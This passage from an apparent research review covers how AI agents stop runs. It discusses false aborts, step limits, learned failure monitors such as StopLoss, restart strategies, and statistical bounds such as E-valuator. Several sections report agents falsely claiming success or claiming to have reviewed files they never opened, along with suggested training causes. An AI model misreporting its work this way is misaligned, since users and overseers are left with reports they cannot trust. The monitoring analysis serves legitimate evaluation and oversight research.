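| A monitor that always predicts the grader's verdict | 20% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

A developer who required a measured false abort rate below 10% would reject the perfect monitor and choose the one that stops a fifth of good runs. This could happen in practice because developers often train monitors on test verdicts. If the tests require a particular function name, a monitor trained on them may stop agents that use another, and more data from the same tests would not correct this.

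Grader errors may account for much of VeriCUA's 13.9% false-acceptance rate on OSWorld in the table. The benchmark's grader marked 201 of 361 runs as failures, and VeriCUA accepted 28 of them. Sun and colleagues believe the grader was wrong about roughly 18 of those 28. Excluding the 18 lowers the rate to 10/183, or 5.5%. The 18 may be an estimate, since the proportion closely matches a separate audit of recorded OSWorld runs, in which another model agreed with VeriCUA in 37 of 57 disputes. The correction also leaves out bad runs that both VeriCUA and the grader accepted, and counting those would raise the rate again.

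If a checker's error rates are known, a simple formula corrects a reported success rate. Let *m* be the reported rate, *a* the share of bad runs that the checker accepts, and *r* the share of good runs that it rejects. The true success rate is

*s = (m − a) / (1 − a − r)*

In the example, this gives (0.45 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20), or 50%, as it should.

Real error rates are less certain. Fara-7B's success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, fell from 32.2% with the benchmark's own verifier to 15.8% when Rosset and colleagues regraded it with the Universal Verifier. The outside annotators labeled runs by the same agent on the same benchmark, so their labels can be used to estimate *a* and *r*. With the labels they gave after seeing the verifier's reasons (*a* = 4%, *r* = 35%), the corrected success rate is about 19%. With their blind labels (*a* = 5%, *r* = 62%), it is about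 33%, almost the same as the 32.2% from the benchmark's own verifier.

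## Why do agents end their own runs too soon?

An agent that declares its task finished acts as its own final checker, usually without access to the tests that will grade the result. For example, an agent that has to open a refrigerator may pull at the door, misread the camera image and conclude that the door is open. It may also give up and report that it cannot reach the door, or report success without having moved. In other runs, a step limit may stop the agent before it reports anything. A benchmark that checks only whether the refrigerator is open records all four cases as the same failure.

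### What agents report when they fail

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot benchmark, gives the clearest breakdown of why agents stop too soon. It tested nine pairings of model and harness on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking blocks or hanging a mug on a rack. Each pairing attempted each task three times. The agent works from camera images and calls `done` when it judges the task complete or cannot proceed, stating whether it succeeded. A hidden verifier then checks the physical outcome, and the agent never sees the verdict.

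| Model and harness | Failed attempts | Agent reported failure | Agent claimed success | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own harness | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| The other six pairings | 392 | 32 | 47 | 313 |
| All nine | 491 | 72 | 74 | 345 |

Agents falsely claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of failed attempts in the top three rows. The rate for the other six pairings was lower, at 12%, only because a limit on tool calls or time usually ended the attempt before the agent could claim anything. Claude Sonnet 5 made one false claim in 73 failed attempts, but 70 of its 75 attempts ended without any claim. When agents did make a claim about a failed attempt, they claimed success about half the time.

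When a harness accepts an agent's report of success without checking it, the relevant error rate is the share of success claims that are false. This share was 5% for GPT-6 Astra, about 27% for Claude Opus 5 in either harness, and 30% across all nine pairings. Agents wrongly reported failure after only two of the 184 successful attempts.

### Stopping with work left to do

Limits ended most of the failed robot attempts, but agents in a different setting usually ended their own runs. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an advocate helps a patient get care. The agent contacts insurers, clinics and suppliers, and can take up to 150 actions. Fourteen models each worked on every case three times, for 1,974 runs in total.

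The agent missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 of these runs. It ended 744 of them (71%) by calling `finish`, and 219 reached the action limit. The paper does not explain the other 90. The agents could see how many actions they had left. In one case, a patient needed a new walker. The agent's brief was to keep going until a usable one had reached her home, and not to stop once it had found the equipment or started a request. None of the 42 runs on that case achieved everything required.

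Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had carried out any operation, such as placing an order. In many of the incomplete runs that ended before the limit, the agent still had both information to find and actions to take.

Vasudevan and colleagues also asked reviewers who did not know the grades to read the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) did so falsely, close to the 30% in the robot study. The 32% is approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48) and others had to settle their disagreements. Completion claims were right 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5.

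Another 34% of all summaries described some work as complete and some as still open. An agent that hands over unfinished work and says so may have stopped too early, but it has not misled anyone. The 233 false claims equal about 22% of the incomplete runs, so most early finishes did not include a clear false claim.

### Nearly finished, or not started

A false claim of success can come from a reasonable misjudgment or have no basis at all. Logs can show how much of the task a model had done when it stopped, but not what it "believed".

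Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, measured this with partial scores. They gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, mostly with the same harness and a 90-minute limit, and split each task into separately graded parts. A run counted as solved if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1. In their breakdown of 660 unsolved runs, 518 ran out of time while the agent was still working, 124 ended by the agent's choice, and the rest had harness errors. (The paper's distribution of scores implies 732 unsolved runs, so the breakdown seems to leave some out.)

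Only 14 of the 124 voluntary exits came at a score of 0.75 or more. The team calls these "false finishes". In one, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 0.92 on a task involving the DuckDB database. In total, 90 runs ended with scores between 0.75 and the pass mark, so most agents that came close to succeeding did not stop by choice and probably ran out of time.

An agent that made a false finish may have had good reason to think it was done. The checks it can see cover command-line behavior, file formats and a few simple examples, while hidden tests with harder inputs determine most of the score. Seven of the 14 false finishes came from different models on the same task, with scores of 0.80–0.87 and about 20 minutes left. This suggests that all seven overlooked the same requirement, or perhaps that the hidden tests were faulty, more than it suggests seven separate errors of judgment.

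The other 110 voluntary exits came at lower scores. Those by Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11. The scores can't show whether the agent gave up or claimed success in these runs.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) found far more unfounded claims. Their agents attempted 1,000 short tasks, such as finding an object or turning on an appliance, in simulated houses. The agents saw only camera images, got no message about whether an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. The benchmark gives one score for reaching the goal and another for reaching it and reporting it correctly.

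The two scores can differ greatly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the goal in about 40% of tasks, but Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, while InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL never sent a report in 201 of the 399 tasks where it reached the goal. It mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out, so its main problem was failing to stop.

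Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem, with 650 false claims of success in 1,000 tasks. In 88% of them, it had made no progress: it had not moved closer to the target, changed any relevant object or met any other part of the goal. Across the ten models studied in detail, 65–88% of false success claims came after no progress, and false claims near the end of a task were rare or absent.

Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misjudged the scene or were using the report as a default way to exit. The rates may also be out of date, since several of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4, are well behind current ones.

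### Claiming to have read files

An agent can also misreport the work it did, even if the result looks fine. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) presents OverclaimBench, in which agents review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection fits within every model's input limit, and the agents can open every file. The study ran twelve models a total of 1,140 times, mostly in their own developers' coding tools.

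The team counted a file as "touched" if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool output. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A model judge then compared the final reports with the record of files touched. In these incomplete reviews:

- 52.8% of reports explicitly claimed a complete review;
- 27.5% did not disclose the gap;
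- 19.6% admitted it.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the team had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

These rates probably overstate how common the problem is in everyday work. The team designed the collections to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

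### Which causes have researchers tested?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion. If a grader reads only the final report, a confident claim may score higher than an honest admission that the work is unfinished, especially on tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, in which case training never taught it to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Both explanations fit the results, but the study didn't test either one.

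Some indirect evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, either by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the gap. The problem persists, but the effect of the training can't be measured without comparing models that differ only in that training. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that sees only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks the log.

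The idea that training on short tasks makes agents stop early has better experimental support, though not from these five benchmarks. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short interactions led agents to stop even when they could have continued, and in which agents left part of their tool budget unused. Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved similarly in BABA-Bench, where it averaged 46 of the 150 permitted actions and never reached the limit in an incomplete run. That is consistent with training on short tasks, but the benchmark has no information about how the model was trained.

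Li and colleagues attribute false finishes to weak self-verification. They infer this from the scores at which agents stopped and did not test whether requiring another check would have prevented the early exits. Skipping the final check probably doesn't explain every false finish. In Luo and colleagues' terminal study, agents nearly always checked their solutions but missed 39% of the wrong ones, which suggests the checks were shallow.

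Advice about checking may not be enough either. Every agent in BABA-Bench started with a list of guides it could open, including one with an instruction to confirm an outcome before reporting a task complete. The paper does not report whether opening that guide reduced false claims. For a guide on patient consent, 29% of runs that opened it had a permission failure, compared with 39% of runs that did not, but the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups of runs.

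Chen and colleagues tested whether agents make false reports because they do not know that their actions have failed. They added one signal for an object out of reach and another for a blocked path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly reported success rose by 13 percentage points, and its false reports fell by 9. GPT-5.4 gained only 2 points, and more than half of its tasks still ended in a false report. Missing feedback therefore explains part of the problem for some models but little of it for others. The agents' instructions also included two warnings against claiming success too readily. When the team removed them for 20 open-weight configurations, rates of correctly reported success changed by at most 4.8 points, so the warnings had little effect.

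To test whether agents stop because they can't find a way forward, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a list of steps known to solve each case. With the list, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached all required outcomes in 97% of runs, up from 38%, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 98%, up from 52%. The team concludes that the main difficulty is finding the right steps. But the list also shows the agent what remains to be done, so the experiment can't distinguish agents that did not know how to continue from agents that wrongly thought they had finished.

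### When is an early ending a stopping error?

An agent that wrongly claims success makes a false acceptance. If it would have succeeded by continuing, it also makes a false abort. An agent makes neither error when it admits failure on a task beyond its ability.

The most convincing examples of agents stopping too soon are in the file reviews. To continue, the agents only had to open more files, and 11 of the 12 models touched every file in some of their runs. The agents that stopped early could probably have finished reading the files, but they might not have completed the review, since even agents that touched every file missed about a third of the planted defects.

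For BABA-Bench, the three runs per case roughly indicate what each model could do. Claude Opus 5 left 26 runs incomplete, 17 of them on cases it completed in another run. Only eight of its 141 runs used all their actions, so at least nine of those 17 ended for some other reason, most likely the agent's own decision. These are plausible false aborts, although an agent may not be able to recover from an earlier mistake.

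Gemini 3.7 Flash looks different because 69 of its 87 incomplete runs were on cases it never completed. More persistence might not have helped in those runs, but three attempts per case are too few to be sure.

In the simulated houses, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 10.8 steps with the two added signals, up from 6.8. Its rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported success rose by less than one point. Most of its early claims had been false acceptances, and few of them seem to have cut off a run that was about to succeed.

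Resuming the stopped agents would test this directly, but an agent that has ended its own run needs a new message to continue. A message saying that something is missing would reveal that the work is wrong. A fair test would send the same neutral request to agents whose work is wrong and to agents whose work is already correct, which would also show how often the request leads agents to spoil correct work. The five studies report no such test.

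## How often do monitors and limits stop runs that would have succeeded?

How often limits and monitors stop runs that would have succeeded depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. A limit of 16 model calls would have stopped none of one model's successful runs and two thirds of another's. Liang and colleagues' monitor, StopLoss, used the same threshold on two coding benchmarks and stopped 1.0% of an agent's successful runs on one and 27.8% on the other. Most such rates come from applying a rule to recorded runs.

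### Fixed limits

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) measured how many calls two models needed to fix bugs in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Each model attempted seven tasks five times, with up to 30 calls per attempt, and a hidden test after every action showed when the code first passed. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, succeeded in 29 of its 35 attempts, always within 16 calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 24, but 16 of those successes came after the 16th call. A 16-call limit based on Luna's results would therefore have cut DeepSeek's successes from 24 to 8.

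A higher limit does not always help. Jain and Vedam also gave Luna 60 calls on four tasks it had failed in all five earlier attempts. One of the 20 new attempts succeeded, at call 17, so none succeeded after call 30. Seventeen of the 20 ended because the model had sent three invalid tool requests in a row. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out occasional late successes.

Other benchmarks show the same dependence on the model and the task. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 steps to sort out conflicting reports from other agents, on tasks whose reference solutions take about 10. Doubling the cap added 1.8 points to Claude Opus 5's score and 10.0 points to Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Gemini had hit the original cap in 89.2% of rounds, so most of those rounds would probably have failed with 40 steps too. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, raising the cap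 from 5 to 10 tool calls improved the tested models' success, but raising it again to 15 helped little.

*SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, scored the same runs as if they had been stopped at various caps from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0–27.7 points between the lowest and highest caps. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51.3 points on average. Scores on tasks with jointed objects changed little, and some agents did slightly worse on them with more steps. The ranking of the agents also changed as the cap rose. According to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what leading agents can do, especially newer ones. A limit that suited last year's models may therefore cause many more false aborts with today's models.

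A developer can also use data to set a limit. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested a step limit tuned to stop about 5% of successful runs. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, the limit stopped 19.8% of failing runs and saved 11.4% of all tokens. A learned monitor with the same 5% target stopped 30.5% of failing runs and saved 20.4% of tokens. Failing runs tend to be longer, so length is a useful signal, but a step limit can act only after the agent has used many steps.

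### How StopLoss learns when to stop

Liang and colleagues cut finished coding runs into windows of up to three consecutive steps and labeled every window from a failed run "abort". In successful runs, they labeled windows ending at one of the last two steps "deliver" and earlier ones "continue". This produced 61,315 labeled windows from 4,867 tasks without anyone judging individual steps.

Five copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model then learned to predict the labels. At each check, every copy receives the step count and the latest window, but not the task description. Each copy's failure score is the probability it gives to "abort" relative to the other two labels, and StopLoss averages the five scores. The models don't write out an answer, so a check costs only about $0.0002.

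A single high score ends a run, so the team based the threshold on the highest score in each of 90 successful runs held out from training. They chose a threshold at which at most 5% of these runs, or four of the 90, would have been false aborts. For runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the threshold was 0.876, and the team kept it unchanged in all later tests. The 5% limit holds for those 90 runs but is not guaranteed on other tasks.

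The three-step windows that StopLoss scores can make a temporary problem look fatal or a wrong patch look finished. In one false abort, an agent working on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had trouble with its terminal. By step 20 its recent output was full of attempts to fix the terminal, and StopLoss gave it a score of 0.955. The recorded run went on to pass its tests. In a SymPy run that StopLoss missed, the score never rose above 0.550. The highest-scoring window showed local tests passing and the agent getting ready to finish, but the patch failed.

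### The same threshold on two benchmarks

On SWE-bench Verified, StopLoss stopped 3 of the 306 Luna runs that would have succeeded (1.0%) and 6 of the 119 that would have failed. On a set of Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, it stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded (27.8%) and 30 of the 69 that would have failed, so more than half of the runs it stopped there would have succeeded.

StopLoss ranked runs about as well on Pro as on Verified, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.62 among windows at similar levels of spending. Liang and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the difference between the benchmarks. Successful runs were longer on Pro, so the monitor checked them more often, and their scores may also have shifted upward.

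Longer runs can explain only a small part of the difference. The median successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, so it was checked three times on Verified and four times on Pro. If every check has the same independent chance of a false alarm, and three checks produce a false abort rate of 1.0%, then four produce about 1.3%, and even the 32 checks in a 100-step run produce only about 10%. Most of the increase to 27.8% therefore probably came from higher scores on the new tasks.

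The false abort rate may also depend on which tasks were used to set the threshold. Luna's threshold came from 90 runs on a third collection of tasks, SWE-rebench. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team set the threshold on runs from Verified and Pro, excluding the test tasks, and the false abort rate on Pro was 8.4%. This is consistent with the idea that a threshold should be set on similar tasks, but the agent was also different, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

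The Pro figures come from tasks in only three software projects. Tests in SWE-Bench Pro also reject many correct patches, so some of the 30 stops that appear correct may have ended runs that would have succeeded.

Liang and colleagues compared StopLoss with larger general-purpose models acting as judges. The judges read the same windows and estimated the probability of failure. Each monitor had its own threshold, again set for 5% false aborts.

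| Agent | Monitor | False aborts, Verified | Failures caught, Verified | False aborts, Pro | Failures caught, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 1.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.2% | 20.2% | 13.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5% | 24.4% | 20.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 19.8% |
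| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 4.3% | 32.3% | 4.7% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 16.8% | 23.6% |

With a 5% target, actual false-abort rates ranged from 0% to 27.8%. StopLoss had few false aborts on Verified mainly because it stopped almost no runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, judging its own runs on Pro, stopped 12.5% of those that would have succeeded and 14.5% of those that would have failed, which is barely better than stopping runs at random. Claude Opus 5 was the only monitor that stayed close to the target and caught nearly a third of the failures on both benchmarks.

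### When does stopping early pay?

Accuracy doesn't settle whether a monitor is worth running, because the monitor itself costs money. Liang and colleagues measure its benefit by the cost per success. Suppose a set of runs costs *C* in total and produces *S* successes, so that each success costs *C/S*. A monitor avoids a share *g* of the cost by stopping runs, adds monitoring costs equal to a share *m* of *C*, and loses a share *r* of the successes. The total cost becomes *C(1 − g + m)* and the number of successes *S(1 − r)*, so the cost per success changes by the factor

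*(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)*

This factor is below 1 only if the share of cost saved (*g*) is greater than the monitoring cost (*m*) plus the share of successes lost (*r*).

Luna's 425 runs on Verified cost $28.44 without a monitor. StopLoss avoided about 7% of that cost, but its checks added back 1.5% ($0.44), and it lost 1.0% of the successes. Overall, the cost per success fell by 4.5%. This small gain would disappear if running StopLoss cost about 3.8 times the team's estimate, which leaves out training and idle hardware. The savings also came from very few runs. In the full set of Luna's Verified runs, three of the eight correct stops accounted for 66% of the cost that correct stops avoided.

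Claude Opus 5 had the best AUROC in the study but raised the cost per success by 34.7% on the same benchmark. It avoided 16% of the cost of Sonnet's runs, but its checks cost 45% as much as the full runs would have, and it stopped 4% of the runs that would have succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on Luna's runs cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. Expensive judges do better when the agent is expensive too. On Pro, where Sonnet's runs cost more, Opus 5 reduced the cost per success by 26.5%.

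The cost per success can also fall when a monitor stops many runs that would have succeeded. On Luna's Pro runs, StopLoss lost 40 of the 144 successes but cut total spending by about 45%, so the cost per success fell by 24.2%. A version of StopLoss built on another small model, Qwen3-8B, lost 16.8% of the successes on Sonnet's Pro runs, twice the main version's 8.4%. Yet it cut the cost per success by 48.1%, compared with 30.6% for the main version.

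On Verified, StopLoss saved about $1.55 after its own costs but lost three successes, so it saved roughly 52 cents per lost success. A developer who values a fixed bug at more than that would have been better off letting Luna's runs finish. In general, stopping without a second attempt is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than *(g − m)/r* times its average cost without the monitor. This multiple is about 5.6 for Luna on Verified and 1.6 for Luna on Pro.

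### Agents that predict their own failure

BAGEN (Lin et al.) had five models judge their own recorded runs turn by turn, then estimated the effect of stopping each run at the first "impossible" judgment. For Claude Opus 4.7, the reported false abort rate was 2.2%, and stopping would have saved 28.2% of the tokens in failed runs. For GPT-5.2 Instant, the figures were 6.6% and 64.1%.

These rates are per prediction. A run contains many predictions, and one wrong "impossible" ends it, so the share of would-be successes that are stopped is probably higher. Lin and colleagues report that the policy lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points across the five models.

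The reported rates are probably too low even as rates per prediction, because the totals seem to include predictions on failed runs, while the definition counts only those on successful runs. Qwen3-235B's total on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is 1,038 predictions, which is too many for the about nine of its 128 runs that succeeded.

Nearly all the false aborts, including all 50 of Opus's and 176 of GPT-5.2's 183, came from Warehouse, one of the four environments, in which the agent manages a simulated supply chain. GPT-5.2's reported false-abort rate there is 13.8%. Lin and colleagues made half of the Warehouse cases feasible, so the rate among feasible cases would be about 28%.

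Results were more encouraging on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where none of the five models wrongly declared a run impossible in its 512 sampled predictions. Stopping would have saved 29.1% of the tokens in Opus's failed runs and 19.5% in GPT-5.2's. The models more often made the mistake of continuing. When a failing run had used 60% of its budget, they still called it feasible more than 70% of the time.

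### Stopping benchmark runs early

A false abort does less damage when nobody needs the agent's work, as in a benchmark. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a benchmark run once its result looks certain and records the predicted result. One predictor checks for signs of success and another for signs of failure. They use features such as the number of edits, the errors so far, the text of recent actions and, where the benchmark provides a reference solution, how closely the agent's work resembles it. For each test, the team trained the predictors on other agents' runs.

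On SWE-bench Verified, the failure predictor stopped 14.4% of runs at a confidence threshold of 0.95, and 96.7% of those runs would have failed. The wrongly stopped runs were about 0.5% of all runs. If at least half of all runs would have succeeded, the false abort rate (the share of would-be successes that were stopped) was below 1%. At a threshold of 0.75, the predictor stopped 28.9% of runs, and wrongly stopped runs rose to 3.6% of all runs.

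The success predictor makes the opposite error, crediting some runs that would have failed. At the 0.95 threshold, it stopped 20.4% of runs and was wrong about 6.1% of those. The two kinds of error partly cancel in an agent's score, which changed by only 1.1 points on average, while the number of steps fell by 26%. They would not cancel in real use, because accepting a bad patch doesn't make up for discarding a good one.

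Errors can also be larger for particular agents than the average. In a test on Terminal-Bench with only the failure predictor, scores fell by 2.0 points on average, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.6 points in one harness and 4.6 in another. Shi and colleagues had trained the predictor without any runs from the model being tested, so it may have learned to predict failure in situations where other models got stuck but Opus 4.5 could have recovered.

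Stopping early can also save money on runs that have already succeeded. In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. Stopping at step 23 would not have been a false abort, provided the harness kept the patch. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues) uses records of earlier runs to decide when to stop writing and comparing patches, and reports cost reductions of 19–55% on SWE-bench Verified.

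### What happens after the alarm

A false abort need not lose the task if the harness tries again. Jain and Vedam give a formula for what a restart is worth. Let *q* be the chance that the current run would succeed and *p* the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. The monitor stops a share *τ* of failing runs and a share *φ* of successful ones. Restarting every stopped run then changes the success rate by

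*(1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)*

The first term is the failed runs that succeed on a second attempt, and the second term is the runs that would have succeeded but that the monitor stopped and that then failed on the second attempt.

Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and a monitor stops 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. The monitor is 90% accurate, but its effect on the success rate depends on how often restarted runs succeed. If they never succeed, the success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 10% of the time, it doesn't change, and if they succeed 80% of the time, it rises by 35 points. Restarting helps when the new attempts succeed more often than the stopped runs would have.

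In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the test tasks without a monitor. With a target of 25% false aborts, the monitor stopped 38.8% of all runs, and about 41% of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Without a second attempt, the success rate would have dropped to about 51%.

The study compared two kinds of restart. In the first, the agent started from scratch. In the second, it began a new conversation but could inspect, apply or ignore the code changes from the stopped run, which the harness presented as unverified. The published rates imply the following for every 100 runs:

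| | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs stopped | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Good runs lost because the second attempt failed | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Failing runs stopped | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Failing runs rescued by the second attempt | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Final success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens compared with no monitor | 18.2% | 43.8% |

About 42% of the restarts from scratch succeeded, but 41% of the alarms had stopped runs that would have succeeded anyway, so the gain was only 0.2 points. When restarts could use the earlier edits, about 55% succeeded. The false abort rate was the same in both cases, but restarts with the earlier edits lost only a third as many good runs as restarts from scratch.

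Part of this advantage arises because the harness lets the old run continue after the alarm until the agent has finished its current series of edits. When the harness stopped runs immediately, 18.8% of the falsely stopped runs ended in failure, compared with 8.8% when it waited. The gains for two other models were smaller, at most 3–4 points. All the results come from 100 test tasks and a single harness.

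Restarting at a fixed point is riskier. Jain and Vedam calculated what would have happened in their SymPy runs if the harness had restarted every unfinished attempt after 16 calls and used the remaining 14 calls for a new attempt. Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.9% to 85.1%, but DeepSeek's would have fallen from 68.6% to 26.3% because DeepSeek usually needed more than 16 calls. Luna's gain came from a single failed attempt on one task. Across all 19 tasks in the study, 12 of them new, Luna's success rate was 68.2% with restarts and 68.4% without them. Jain and Vedam did not test a learned monitor, which might have let DeepSeek's slower runs continue.

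### What a second attempt should inherit

Starting from a failed run can hurt the next attempt. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes a test in which agents take over Terminal-Bench tasks that a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, had failed. Five models solved an average of 26.3% of the original tasks when they started fresh, but 11.2% of the tasks they took over. Some of this drop may reflect task difficulty, since the second set contains only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed.

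Letta also varied what the new agent received from the failed run. Results were worse when it received only the leftover files and other changes, worse still with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the complete list. This supports the decision in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* to discard the old conversation and suggests that keeping the old edits should be optional.

A small experiment by Jain and Vedam had a similar result. When Luna repeatedly sent invalid tool requests, they gave it a fresh conversation but left all its earlier changes in place. Luna succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost rose by 57%. However, Luna almost never solved these four tasks under any conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on easier tasks.

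The best model for fresh tasks may not be the best at taking over a stopped run. In Letta's test, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start (34.8%) but came third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start and came first at recovery. Both models are now well out of date, but a developer who plans to hand stopped runs to another model can repeat the test with current ones.

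## Can the rate of false aborts be bounded in advance?

A developer can bound the average share of good runs that a monitor will stop, but only for future runs that resemble the runs used to calculate the bound. The bound also has to cover a whole run, because a monitor that rarely errs at any one check can still wrongly stop a large share of good runs if it checks each run many times.

### How false aborts add up

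Suppose a monitor checks every run ten times, and each check wrongly stops 5% of the good runs that reach it. About 60% of good runs (0.95¹⁰) then pass all ten checks, and the monitor wrongly stops the other 40%.

Checks on the same run rarely make independent errors, since a run that looks odd at step 5 often still looks odd at step 8. *Doomed from the Start* gives the example of two checks that each pass 98% of good runs. Together they pass 98% if they stop the same good runs and 96% if they stop different ones. Ten checks that would each stop 5% of all good runs could together stop anywhere from 5% to 50%.

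One safe solution is to divide the allowance among the checks. If the limit is 5% and there are ten checks, each may stop at most 0.5% of good runs, so the total can't exceed 5% however the errors overlap. But when they do overlap, much of the allowance goes unused, and the developer has to know the number of checks beforehand.

### E-valuator: evidence that accumulates

E-valuator (Sadhuka et al., December 2025, revised May 2026) turns any verifier's scores for the steps of a run into a stopping rule with a limit on the rate of false aborts. The rule starts from the hypothesis that the run will succeed and stops the run only when the scores provide enough evidence against that hypothesis.

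The evidence is a ratio. Let *p₁* be the probability density of a sequence of scores among successful runs, and *p₀* its density among failing runs. After step *t*, the evidence is

*Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)*

A ratio of 10 means that these scores are ten times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

Suppose a verifier gives only high and low scores and that the steps are independent. Low scores make up 20% of scores in successful runs and 60% in failing runs. Each low score multiplies the ratio by 3 (60%/20%), and each high score multiplies it by 0.5 (40%/80%). Starting from 1, the scores low, low, high, low bring the ratio to 13.5. Another low score brings it to 40.5, which is above 20, the threshold for a 5% limit on false aborts.

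The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, a result about fair bets. The ratio is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at every step that the run will fail. If the run is going to succeed, these bets are fair. In the example, the money triples 20% of the time and halves 80% of the time, which averages out to no change. Gamblers who make only fair bets can't average more than $1, no matter when they stop. If more than 5% of them reached $20 and stopped, they alone would bring the average above $1. So at most 5% of successful runs can ever reach a ratio of 20, however many checks there are. For any limit *α*, the threshold is 1/*α*.

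Nobody knows the true densities, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from finished runs. For each step, it trains a simple classifier to predict success from the scores so far. If the classifier gives a run a chance *g* of success, and a share *π* of all runs succeed, the estimated ratio is

*(1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)*

With *g* at 20% and *π* at 60%, the ratio is 6.

Errors in these estimates make the gambler's bets slightly unfair, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1/*α* threshold with estimated ratios on math solutions by the small model Mistral-7B. The rate of false aborts exceeded the limit at both *α* = 5% and *α* = 10%.

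E-valuator's recommended version therefore sets the threshold from data. Like StopLoss, it records the maximum score of each successful calibration run, which accounts for the repeated checks. The score is the ratio, which must be estimated without using the calibration runs. A threshold above 95% of the maxima of all successful runs would stop at most 5% of them, but the developer has only a sample of these runs.

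### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest maximum among *n* successful runs. The rule stops more than 5% of good runs only if all *n* maxima fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. For 59 runs, that probability is 4.8%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rule stops at most 5% of good runs.

In general, for a limit *α* and an accepted chance *δ* that the threshold is too low, the minimum is

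*n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)*

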